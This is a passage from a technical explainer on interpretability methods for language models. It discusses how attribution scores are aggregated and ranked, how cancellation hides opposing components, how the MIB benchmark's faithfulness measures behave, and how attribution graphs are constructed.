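For the other methods, researchers measured overall accuracy, which changes little when a method badly underestimates a few components. A more direct test would use components whose direct effect is several times their total effect, like the Pythia-12B neurons that GradDrop recovered. Activation patching could show whether a method estimates the total effect correctly, and path patching could show whether it reveals the opposing effects.

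## What is lost when scores are summed over prompts and token positions?

Most attribution experiments use many prompts, and each prompt has many tokens. Each component therefore gets many scores, which researchers combine into one before ranking the component against others. If they add the signed scores, positive and negative ones offset each other, even when every score is accurate. If they remove the signs first, nothing cancels, but random variation no longer averages out.

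### The order of two operations

Suppose a head contributes +2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. There are two ways to turn this into a single absolute score:

- Average first, then take the absolute value: |(2 − 2)/2| = 0.
- Take absolute values first, then average: (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

If a head's positive and negative contributions cancel, taking the absolute value of their sum puts the head at the bottom of the ranking, while summing their absolute values could put it at the top. The two results are equal only when all of the head's contributions have the same sign.

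Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which is 0 for this head. But their estimate averages the absolute values of the attribution scores, which gives 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* had already averaged absolute values in this way.

They take the absolute value of each estimated effect before averaging over prompts because inaccurate estimates can cancel more completely than the real effects do. For example, suppose a head's real effects are +2.0 on half the prompts and −1.6 on the rest, an average of +0.2. If attribution patching underestimates the positive effect by 20%, the scores are +1.6 and −1.6, and their signed average is 0. Taking absolute values first gives 1.6, which keeps the head high enough in the ranking for activation patching to check it. The same problem arises when direct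 and indirect effects nearly balance, except that the cancellation there is across paths rather than prompts.

The head with effects of +2 and −2 would also rank high. But activation patching on the whole set would give an average effect of 0, and the head would be excluded. Only someone who checked each prompt separately would notice it.

### The cancellation ratio

To measure how much effects offset each other across prompts, Kramár and colleagues define

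cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of absolute effects)

| Effects on four prompts | Absolute value of the average | Average of absolute values | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +2, +2, +2, −2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Half the ratio is the share of the total absolute effect that goes against the overall direction. In the second row, that share is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

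Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio for Pythia models of several sizes on 120 pairs of name sentences. They plotted the ratios for components with larger and smaller total effects, and describe cancellation as frequent but give no summary figure. They used measured effects rather than attribution scores, so estimation error can't explain the cancellation. All 120 pairs come from one template and six names, so the effects of some components change sign even between sentences that differ only in their names.

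They did not measure how many false negatives this cancellation causes. Their argument for taking absolute values first therefore depends on how common cancellation is and on the plausible assumption that inaccurate scores make it worse.

Copy suppression is one reason a component's contribution can change sign. Head L10H7, which performs copy suppression, raises the loss on web text almost as often as it lowers it.

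Cancellation may affect other heads in the name-task circuit too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* plots edge scores by the role of the head each edge starts from. Scores for edges from name movers and negative name movers tend to have opposite signs, as expected, but scores for edges from earlier heads, such as those that detect the repeated name, are centred on zero. This could mean that individual edges change sign between prompts, or that some edges always help and others always hurt. Only the first would make an edge's scores cancel when averaged over prompts.

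### Token positions

In an earlier example, a head scored +0.8 at one position and −0.7 at another, for a total of +0.1. Unlike a sum over prompts, this total corresponds to a single experiment. Replacing the head's output at every position in one run would change the metric by about +0.1, as long as the linear estimate holds. But the total hides two larger effects that patching each position separately would reveal.

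Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes a ranking. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small on the name task and ranked them in two ways. For the first ranking, they summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts. For the second, they summed signed scores over the positions in each prompt, then summed the absolute values of those totals over prompts. Any difference between the rankings therefore comes from cancellation between positions.

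| Part of the ranking | Edges that differ | Edges that differ in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

About one in six of the top 1% of edges in one ranking was missing from the top 1% of the other. The order of the edges also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the top 1%, compared with 0.985 in the control. The control applied the same method to different subsets of the data to show how much a ranking changes by chance.

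#### Many small effects

Adding up absolute scores over positions also has a drawback, because many small scores can outweigh one large score. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions totals 1.5 and outranks an edge that scores 1.0 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues compared this total with each edge's highest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control, so the choice between total and maximum matters about as much as cancellation does.

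They address this by scoring each edge separately at each position. They also score edges that run between positions, through the queries, keys and values of attention heads. A position-aware circuit can then include an edge only at the positions where it matters, whereas an ordinary circuit must include it at every position or none. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. But much of this reduction could come from leaving out positions where an edge does nothing, so the result doesn't show how much avoiding cancellation helped.

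#### Matching positions across prompts

Scores at each position are easy to average across prompts only if the position has the same role in every prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the first name, but in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the second. Averaging by position would mix scores for the right name with scores for the wrong one, so Haklay and colleagues treated these two types of sentence as separate datasets.

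One way to handle prompts of different lengths is to divide the text into spans with similar roles, such as the subject, and treat each span as one position. This method sums signed scores within each span, averages them over prompts, and takes absolute values only to choose edges for the circuit. An edge that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest therefore still gets 0, and effects can also cancel between tokens within a span.

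#### A task with less cancellation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found less cancellation on a copying task. Each prompt repeats the start of an earlier sequence (A B C D … A B C), and the model has to continue with D. They used EAP-IG to score edges at each position in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they summed the signed scores over positions, cancellation removed 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. Each score already covered a whole set of prompts, so this figure leaves out any cancellation between prompts.

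The design of the task probably explains part of the difference. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical for the first 17 positions, where every score is exactly zero. The last of the five remaining positions has 64% to 74% of the total absolute score, which leaves less at the other positions to offset it. In the name experiment, Haklay and colleagues replaced all the names with unrelated ones, so the prompts already differ at the second word.

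A total over all edges depends mostly on the largest scores, so it can change by as little as 10% even if a few edges cancel completely, while a comparison of rankings counts every edge that moves in or out of the top group equally.

### Where current methods remove the sign

The order of operations varies between methods:

| Method | Over token positions | Over prompts | Where effects can cancel |
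|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, true contribution | Kept separate | Signed average | Between prompts |
| Kramár and colleagues, estimate | Kept separate | Average of absolute values | Neither |
| Haklay and colleagues | Signed sum within each span | Signed average | Within spans and between prompts |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, standard EAP-IG scores | Signed sum | Signed average | Between positions and between prompts |

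*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also sums signed scores over positions. For attention heads, it sums over the coordinates of the head's output vector as well. This second sum is the dot product in the attribution formula. Taking absolute values before this sum would make the score depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

An alternative to averaging over prompts is to select the highest-scoring components on each prompt, such as the top 10%, and count how often each component appears. With a threshold of 50%, the task's circuit contains the components selected on at least half the prompts. If the selection uses absolute scores, a head that scores +2 on some prompts and −2 on others could qualify on all of them. Each selection counts equally, however large the score, so a few extreme prompts can't dominate the result.

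Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG scores, the task's circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the components selected for each prompt when those components were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. Most of the neurons that matter on one prompt don't rank highly on most others, so an average over prompts, signed or unsigned, does not reliably identify the neurons that matter on a particular prompt.

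*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the sign at a different step, when combining edge scores into a score for a component. It takes the absolute value of each attached edge's score before adding them up, so a head with edges at +0.9 and −0.8 gets 1.7 instead of 0.1. As with token positions, the drawback is that a component with many weak edges can outrank one with a single strong edge.

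### The case for averaging first

Signed averaging also removes noise. In this invented example, component A has a small but steady effect, while component B is irrelevant and its scores vary randomly around zero.

| Component | Scores on four prompts | Absolute value of the average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | +1.2, −0.9, +0.7, −1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |

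Taking absolute values before averaging ranks B above A. Adding more prompts to the signed average doesn't, because B's positive and negative scores still cancel. If B's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their signed average over 100 prompts is typically within about 0.1 of zero, while the average of their absolute values stays near 0.8 as prompts are added.

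*Beyond Patching* averages signed gradients over M paraphrases of each prompt to reduce the noise specific to one wording. If that noise is independent across paraphrases, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so the five paraphrases used in the experiments reduce it to about 45% of its original size.

The same paper also measures how often these gradients agree in sign. The measure is 1 when all five paraphrases give a parameter's gradient the same sign, 0.6 for a four-to-one split and 0.2 for a three-to-two split. Random signs would average 0.375. In GPT-2 small, the mean was 0.62 on the name task and ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across 12 tasks. The signs agree more often than chance predicts, but many still change when only the wording does. This is indirect evidence about attribution scores, because the gradients are for the model's weights and don't include a change in activation.

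Averaging signed scores cancels only errors that change sign. If attribution patching underestimates a component's effect on every prompt, the error remains in the average. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a component's errors tend to recur.

#### Does it matter on average, or does it ever matter?

The two orders also measure different things. A signed average measures whether a component helps or hurts overall, which depends on the mix of prompts. L10H7, for example, looks harmful on the name task but would look nearly neutral on a set of prompts where its help and harm balance. An average of absolute values comes closer to measuring whether the component ever matters, in either direction.

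Averaging absolute scores can still miss rare effects. A component that contributes +5 on one prompt in 100 and nothing on the rest averages 0.05 with or without absolute values. Its maximum absolute score would reveal the effect, but a maximum is even more sensitive to noise because a single extreme score determines it.

Taking absolute values before summing makes most sense when activation patching follows, as in AtP*. Patching would show that component B has no real effect, though some runs would be wasted on it. If the attribution scores are the final result, B stays ranked above A.

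Researchers can calculate both averages from the same per-prompt scores, without running the model again. A large gap between them shows that a component's scores change sign, but not whether the changes are real or just noise. Over 100 prompts, a component with purely random scores, like B, would typically have a cancellation ratio of about 0.9, close to the ratio of 1 for the head that alternates between +2 and −2.

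Splitting the prompts by some property can distinguish the two cases. If the head contributes +2 whenever the correct name comes first and −2 whenever it comes second, its averages for the two groups are +2 and −2. Component B would average close to zero in both groups.

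## Should components be ranked by signed or by absolute score?

After scoring the components, researchers must decide which ones to keep in the circuit. Ranking by signed score keeps the components that raise the metric most and leaves out those that lower it. Ranking by absolute score keeps the largest effects in either direction. Suppose a model has four components whose contributions add up, with scores of +5, +3, −4 and +1, so the full model's metric is 5.

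| Number kept | By signed score | Faithfulness | By absolute score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 1.0 | +5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +5, +3 | 1.6 | +5, −4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | +5, +3, +1 | 1.8 | +5, −4, +3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | All | 1.0 | All | 1.0 |

With two or three components, the signed ranking exceeds the full model because it leaves out the one opponent. The absolute ranking falls short because it adds the opponent before it has added all the helpers that the opponent offsets. Neither ranking selects the pairs that come closest to the full model, which are +5 with +1 (1.2) and +3 with +1 (0.8).

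The one-component circuit matches the full model exactly, but only because the three missing contributions, +3, +1 and −4, add up to zero. A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness of 1 and still be incomplete.

### What circuit-finding methods chose

An early automated method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. If removing an edge worsens the metric by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves it out permanently. With the logit difference as the metric, this rule discards negative components at any threshold, because removing them improves the metric. With a threshold of 2, it would keep only +5 and +3 in the example. Using KL divergence from the full model's predictions avoids this problem in principle, since removing a strongly negative component also changes the predictions.

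Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and tested it with both kinds of metric. They acknowledge that ACDC tends to miss some parts of known circuits, such as the negative name movers, and that its results depend heavily on the metric.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* kept the edges with the largest absolute scores, so strongly negative edges could enter the circuit.

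Hanna and colleagues also used absolute scores in EAP-IG, their version with integrated gradients. They note that signed scores would produce circuits that perform better, but would leave out important components that hurt performance, such as the heads that oppose the right name. They wanted their circuits to be complete as well as faithful, but had no practical way to test completeness. Wang and colleagues had tested it by removing further components from both a circuit and the full model, then comparing the two. Hanna and colleagues consider this test demanding, and it is unclear which components to remove.

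#### From a ranking to a circuit

Taking the top edges from a ranking often leaves a component with no incoming or no outgoing edges, so it contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit by greedy search. They start from the logits and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. At the end, they remove any component that still has no inputs.

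A circuit that includes a suppressing head also has to include the head's inputs. L10H7 responds to a name that earlier heads predict, so a circuit that keeps L10H7's output edge for its high absolute score but leaves out the edges from those heads wouldn't reproduce most of L10H7's suppression.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits from edge attribution patching and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared when the metric was logit difference but not when it was KL divergence. All these circuits used absolute scores, so the ranking rule alone can't explain the gap. The gradient estimates may have exaggerated the scores of some negative edges, which would have put those edges in the circuit too early, but Hanna and colleagues did not test this.

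### How the metric can hide opposition

A negative component can also get a low absolute score because of the metric. Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, with a logit difference of 5 in favour of the correct one, which gives that token a probability of 99.3%. The table compares removing a component that contributes +4 with removing one that contributes −4.

| Component removed | Change in logit difference | Change in probability of the right token | KL divergence from the full model |
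|---|---|---|---|
| Helper, +4 | −4 | −26.2 percentage points | 0.280 |
| Opponent, −4 | +4 | +0.7 percentage points | 0.020 |

The two effects on the logit difference are equally large. The helper's effect on probability is about 40 times as large as the opponent's, because the right token's probability is already close to 100%. The helper's effect on KL divergence is 14 times as large. A threshold of 0.1 on KL divergence would keep the helper and drop the opponent, which may be one reason ACDC misses negative heads even with this metric.

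Zhang and Nanda describe the same problem at the other end of the scale in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When they patch clean activations into a corrupted run, the correct token's probability often starts near zero. A negative component can hardly lower it further, so the component seems to have no effect.

Hanna and colleagues therefore use the logit difference for tasks with one right answer. For tasks with several right answers, such as completing a date with any later year, they use the difference in total probability between right and wrong answers, because logits can't be added up the way probabilities can. GPT-2 small scores 0.81 out of 1 on the date task, which leaves little room for the metric to rise when an opposing component is removed. It scores only 0.16 on subject–verb agreement, so the upper limit is much less of a problem for that task.

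#### KL divergence has no direction

KL divergence is never negative, and it increases whether the removed component supports the answer or suppresses it. Activation patching with this metric therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of component, and ranking by signed score gives the same order as ranking by absolute score. Identifying the components that suppress the answer requires a second, signed metric, such as the logit difference.

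EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a surprisingly faithful circuit on one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, in which the model had to name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". With 2,000 edges, the circuit matched the full model, and neither circuit based on activation patching did nearly as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well because it lacks important heads that lower the metric.

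### The benchmark's two measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different goals. Some want to find the components that make a model perform well, and others want every component with a strong effect, good or bad. Some studies select components for one goal and evaluate the circuit for the other. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore has a measure for each. Both start from the faithfulness of a circuit C:

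f(C) = [metric(C) − metric(empty circuit)] / [metric(full model) − metric(empty circuit)]

In the empty circuit, every component has its corrupted activation. If C_k is a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. A higher CPR is better, and it has no upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Because CMD uses the absolute difference from 1 at each circuit size, overshooting at one size can't cancel undershooting at another.

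The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. In the opening example, if each component counts as a quarter of the model, the signed ranking has the higher CPR (1.225 versus 0.625) and the absolute ranking has the lower CMD (0.375 versus 0.475), so each ranking does better on the measure it is meant for.

#### Large circuits dominate both measures

The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of edges, and joins the results with straight lines. The sizes are much closer together at the lower end, so small circuits get very little weight. Circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges account for 85% of the total weight, and those with 5% or less account for about 7%.

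A good CMD mainly shows that circuits with at least 20% of the edges behave like the full model. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, that means circuits of about 6,500 edges or more. This is a poor match for how researchers use circuits. Hanna and colleagues, for example, look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges because larger ones are hard to interpret.

#### Same scores, different selection

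Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. The table gives some of its results on the public test set.

| Model and task | CPR (signed ranking) | CMD (absolute ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, name task | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B, name task | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, name task | 2.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.00 |
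| Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions | 0.98 | 0.22 |

On the name task, circuits selected by signed score far exceed the model, while those selected by absolute score stay close to it. Opposing edges therefore have a large combined effect in all four models, and a circuit must include them to match the model's behavior.

A CPR near 1 doesn't prove that a task involves little opposition. On the harder science questions, Edin and colleagues reached a CPR of 1.65 with GIM, compared with 0.98 for EAP-IG. They suggest that GIM's CPR may be higher because it distinguishes positive from negative contributions more accurately. If so, EAP-IG's signed ranking still included opposing edges in the circuit.

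Accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit. Activation patching on each edge gave a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the name task, but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples for this slow method, and the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. For example, L11H10 and L10H7 are both negative name movers in GPT-2, and removing L11H10 hardly matters while L10H7 is present. L11H10's score in the intact circuit would therefore be near zero, whether signed or absolute.

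### What does a CPR above 5 mean?

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report a CPR of 5.62 for Gemma-2 on the name task, using EAP-IG scores and greedy selection. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition and accounts for a quarter of the total. The smaller circuits must therefore have an average faithfulness of about

(5.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 7.2

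Relative to the empty circuit, the logit difference in favour of the right name is about seven times as large in these circuits as in the full model. If effects were additive, this could happen only if the circuits left out edges whose effects add up to a large negative number.

A circuit like this may identify the parts that promote the right answer, but it doesn't explain the model's actual output. The model's preference for the right name is what remains after strong suppression, much of which the circuit leaves out.

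The figure doesn't measure suppression precisely, because removing an edge also changes the outputs of later components and the final layer norm. It also depends on how the circuits are built. Mueller and colleagues obtained 3.20 with the same scoring method, model, task and public test set. They took the top edges directly instead of using greedy search, which may explain part of the difference.

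### Does CMD penalise methods for finding negative components?

Edin and colleagues argue that CMD is flawed because, when a method correctly gives a negative component a high absolute score, that component enters the circuit, lowers its faithfulness and worsens the CMD. This objection can be tested on the opening example with three methods that score the other components correctly but give different scores to the component whose true effect is −4.

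| Score given to the −4 component | Order of entry (true effects) | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (correct) | +5, −4, +3, +1 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.375 |
| −2 (too small) | +5, +3, −4, +1 | 1.0, 1.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| 0 (missed) | +5, +3, +1, −4 | 1.0, 1.6, 1.8, 1.0 | 0.475 |

With two components, the correct method's circuit is 0.8 away from the full model and the other two methods' circuits are 0.6 away, which is consistent with the objection. Across all sizes, though, the method that misses the opponent entirely has the worst CMD, because its three-component circuit overshoots by 0.8.

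But the method that underestimates the opponent has the best CMD. Because of this error, the opponent enters the circuit after the +3 helper, which keeps the total closer to 5. So CMD can favour a less accurate method, as the objection claims, but detecting negative components doesn't always make the score worse.

In the real benchmark, the problem probably matters most for small circuits, where a few components with large negative scores can be added before the positive ones they offset. These circuits carry little weight, and the low CMDs on the name task show that circuits chosen by absolute score can match the model closely overall.

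CPR is also a poor test of whether a method finds negative components. All three methods in the table have a CPR of 1.225, because the signed ranking puts the opponent last whether its score is −4, −2 or 0. In a model with thousands of irrelevant edges, a missed opponent would rank among them instead of last, so it would enter the circuit sooner and lower the CPR. Even then, a high CPR would show only that a method had kept opponents out, not that it had measured their effects correctly.

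### Edges with unstable signs

A ranking by signed score works only if the signs are reliable. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data and checked whether each edge kept its sign, ignoring edges with an average score very close to zero. The sign changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the name task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

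#### Filtering by bootstrapping

Their first remedy is to remove edges with unstable scores by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data to see how much a result varies:

1. From a dataset of N examples, draw τ new sets of N examples, allowing repeats. Nikankin and colleagues used τ = 10.
2. Score every edge on each set.
3. Calculate each edge's mean score μ and standard deviation σ across the sets.
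4. Keep the edge only if the interval μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ lies entirely on one side of a significance threshold, and use μ as its score.

Dividing by √τ makes this filter less strict than it looks. The spread of scores across resampled sets already estimates the uncertainty from having limited data, and drawing more sets narrows the interval without adding data. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and ten sets, the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62, so the edge passes if the threshold is 0. Yet if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the resampled sets would give the edge a negative score.

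The filter also can't separate noise from real effects that change sign. It would probably remove an edge that contributes +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest, because the edge's average is near zero on every resampled set.

#### The positive-negative ratio

The second remedy addresses the ranking by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues observed that it can select too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. Their rule for a circuit of k edges uses a positive-negative ratio (PNR) between 0 and 1:

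1. Take PNR × k edges from the top of the signed ranking.
2. Fill the remaining places with the edges that have the highest absolute scores, whatever their sign.

The ratio sets only a minimum share of positive edges, because the second step can add more. In the opening example, a two-component circuit with a ratio of 0.5 includes +5 first and then −4, for a faithfulness of 0.2. With a ratio of 1, it includes +5 and +3, for a faithfulness of 1.6. No ratio gives a two-component circuit a faithfulness near 1.

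Their third change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming (ILP). A solver looks for the set of at most k edges with the highest total score, while keeping every component in the circuit connected. When they combine ILP with the ratio rule, they also require the minimum share of positive edges.

#### Results on the validation data

The table gives the CMD for each change on the validation data, which Nikankin and colleagues used to choose their settings. Lower is better.

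| Model and task | Greedy | Ratio rule | Bootstrapping | ILP | ILP and ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0965 | 0.0370 | 0.0370 |
| Qwen-2.5, name task | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.2849 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 |
| Gemma-2, name task | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0350 | 0.0646 | 0.0590 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.3260 | 0.1348 | 0.1348 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.0906 | 0.1253 | 0.1047 |
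| Gemma-2, easier science questions | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0489 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 |

The ratio rule alone improved the CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three. The clearest improvement was for GPT-2 on the name task, where the rule cut the CMD almost in half.

Bootstrapping alone raised the CPR in all six cases but made the CMD worse in four. For Qwen-2.5 on the name task, the CMD became 11 times as large. Removing edges with unstable signs can therefore improve a circuit's performance while making it less like the full model. At least some of these edges aren't noise, because removing only noise would have made little difference to the CMD.

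More resampling didn't reliably help. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the CPR was 1.39 with five resampled sets, 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen. The last figure is below the 1.24 from greedy selection without filtering.

#### Results on the test data

Nikankin and colleagues chose ILP with the ratio rule for CMD, and ILP with bootstrapping for CPR. They then compared both with greedy selection on the public test set.

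| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, ILP and ratio rule | CPR, greedy | CPR, ILP and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, name task | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, name task | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
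| Gemma-2, easier science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The combined method improved the CMD in four of six cases, but only by 1% to 5%. It did worse in the other two, both with Gemma-2, by 16% on the name task and 3% on multiple-choice questions.

The ratio rule may not have caused even the four improvements. In those four cases, adding it to ILP made no difference on the validation data. It changed the result only in the two cases where the combined method did worse than greedy selection on the test data.

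The results for different ratios are also hard to reconcile with the rule as described. With ILP, requiring at least 60% to 90% positive edges gave exactly the same CMDs as having no requirement, while requiring only 30% changed most of them. Any circuit that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one, so this shouldn't happen unless the solver stopped before finding the best circuit. The figures for the ratio rule on its own are better evidence, but they are mixed.

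Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the best ratio depends on the model and task, and that ILP becomes slow with many edges. ILP found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. They conclude that attribution scores don't measure the importance of edges well enough for a better search to help much.

If a ratio is chosen because it gives a good CMD, the share of negative edges in the resulting circuit does not measure how much suppression the model uses. Many combinations of positive and negative components can add up to the right total, as the single +5 component did in the opening example.

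### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in a shared task based on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues report that no method was clearly best, and that the winner seemed to depend on the measure. The entry from Nikankin and colleagues had especially good CMDs. The highest CPRs came from a hybrid method that averages the scores of three versions of edge attribution patching and another method that learns which edges to remove.

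The teams' results come from a private test set, but the baseline figures beside them match Mueller and colleagues' figures for the public set. This table instead uses Mueller and colleagues' private-set results for EAP-IG on the name task.

| Model | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, Nikankin and colleagues | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
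| Qwen-2.5 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Better selection barely changed the CPR in the three smaller models but increased it by 17% in Llama-3.1. The CMDs were already too low to improve much. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the entry's CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

The hybrid method had a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the name task and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, but its CMDs of 0.03 and 0.02 were no better than those of EAP-IG. Combining several sets of scores may help identify edges that oppose the answer and so keep them out of a signed ranking. The team did not enter results for the two larger models.

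### Components that inhibit but raise the metric

A component can inhibit other components and still have a positive score. In GPT-2's name circuit, S-inhibition heads stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. This raises the logit difference, so a signed ranking places these heads among the components that support the correct answer.

In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that edge attribution patching lost some S-inhibition heads when they removed about 94% of the edges. They ranked edges by absolute score, which protects components only if their scores are large, and the S-inhibition heads had low scores. Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the way these heads work together with other components.

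Gu and colleagues' solution is to use attribution scores only for a generous first selection of edges. A slower method then learns which of these to remove by comparing the circuit's output with the full model's. The combined method kept all four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10), and its circuit had a logit difference of 3.42, compared with 3.13 for edge attribution patching alone. It took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for edge attribution patching alone and 2,921 for the slower method alone. They tested only one task in one small model, so it isn't clear how often a generous first selection is enough to keep such heads.

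A signed ranking wouldn't have solved this problem. It would have put the strongly negative edges below the S-inhibition heads, but the heads would still have ranked below every edge with a larger positive score.

### Which ranking suits which purpose?

A signed ranking is appropriate for finding the components that produce a right answer, or a small circuit that can perform a task by itself. The circuit's faithfulness is then likely to be above 1, which is a sign that it lacks opposing components, not that it is a better explanation.

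An absolute ranking is better for explaining how a model produces its actual output, including why it isn't more confident and how removing a component might change the result. It also suits a first pass to select components for activation patching, as in AtP*. Small circuits need care, because adding one component with a large negative score can sharply lower faithfulness before the positive components it offsets are included.

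Some rankings use scores that are never negative. In *Beyond Patching*, for example, Zhang and colleagues score components by how consistently and strongly they feature in the gradients across prompts. A suppressing head can therefore rank highly without its score showing that it suppresses. They evaluate a ranking by replacing the top components' activations with corrupted ones and measuring how quickly the metric departs from its normal value. In the opening example, replacing +5 and +3 changes the metric by 8, while replacing +5 and −4 changes it by only 1. A ranking that places strong components of opposite sign together at the top therefore does worse on this test.

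The simplest option for studying suppression is to rank helpers and opponents separately and publish both lists with signed scores. In the example, the helpers are +5, +3 and +1, and the only opponent is −4. The opponent's rank then doesn't depend on the helpers' scores, and readers can see that the full model's 5 is the sum of +9 from the helpers and −4 from the opponent.

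## What happens to inhibition when an attribution graph is pruned?

An attribution graph explains a single prediction by linking learned features with positive and negative effects. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, usually with a method that ignores the signs of the effects. Strong inhibition from a single feature generally survives, but pruning removes part of any inhibition that is spread over many weak features. Features that inhibition has switched off are missing even from the full graph.

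### How the graph is built

The current method comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP layers that consists of features, most of them inactive on any given token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. In their version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activation is

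a = JumpReLU(encoder vector · residual stream)

JumpReLU leaves an input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold and outputs 0 otherwise. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues make the effects between features linear on that prompt by fixing the attention weights and layer-norm scales at their values from the original run. They also add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. The resulting model matches the real model's output exactly on that prompt, but may use different mechanisms.

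The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

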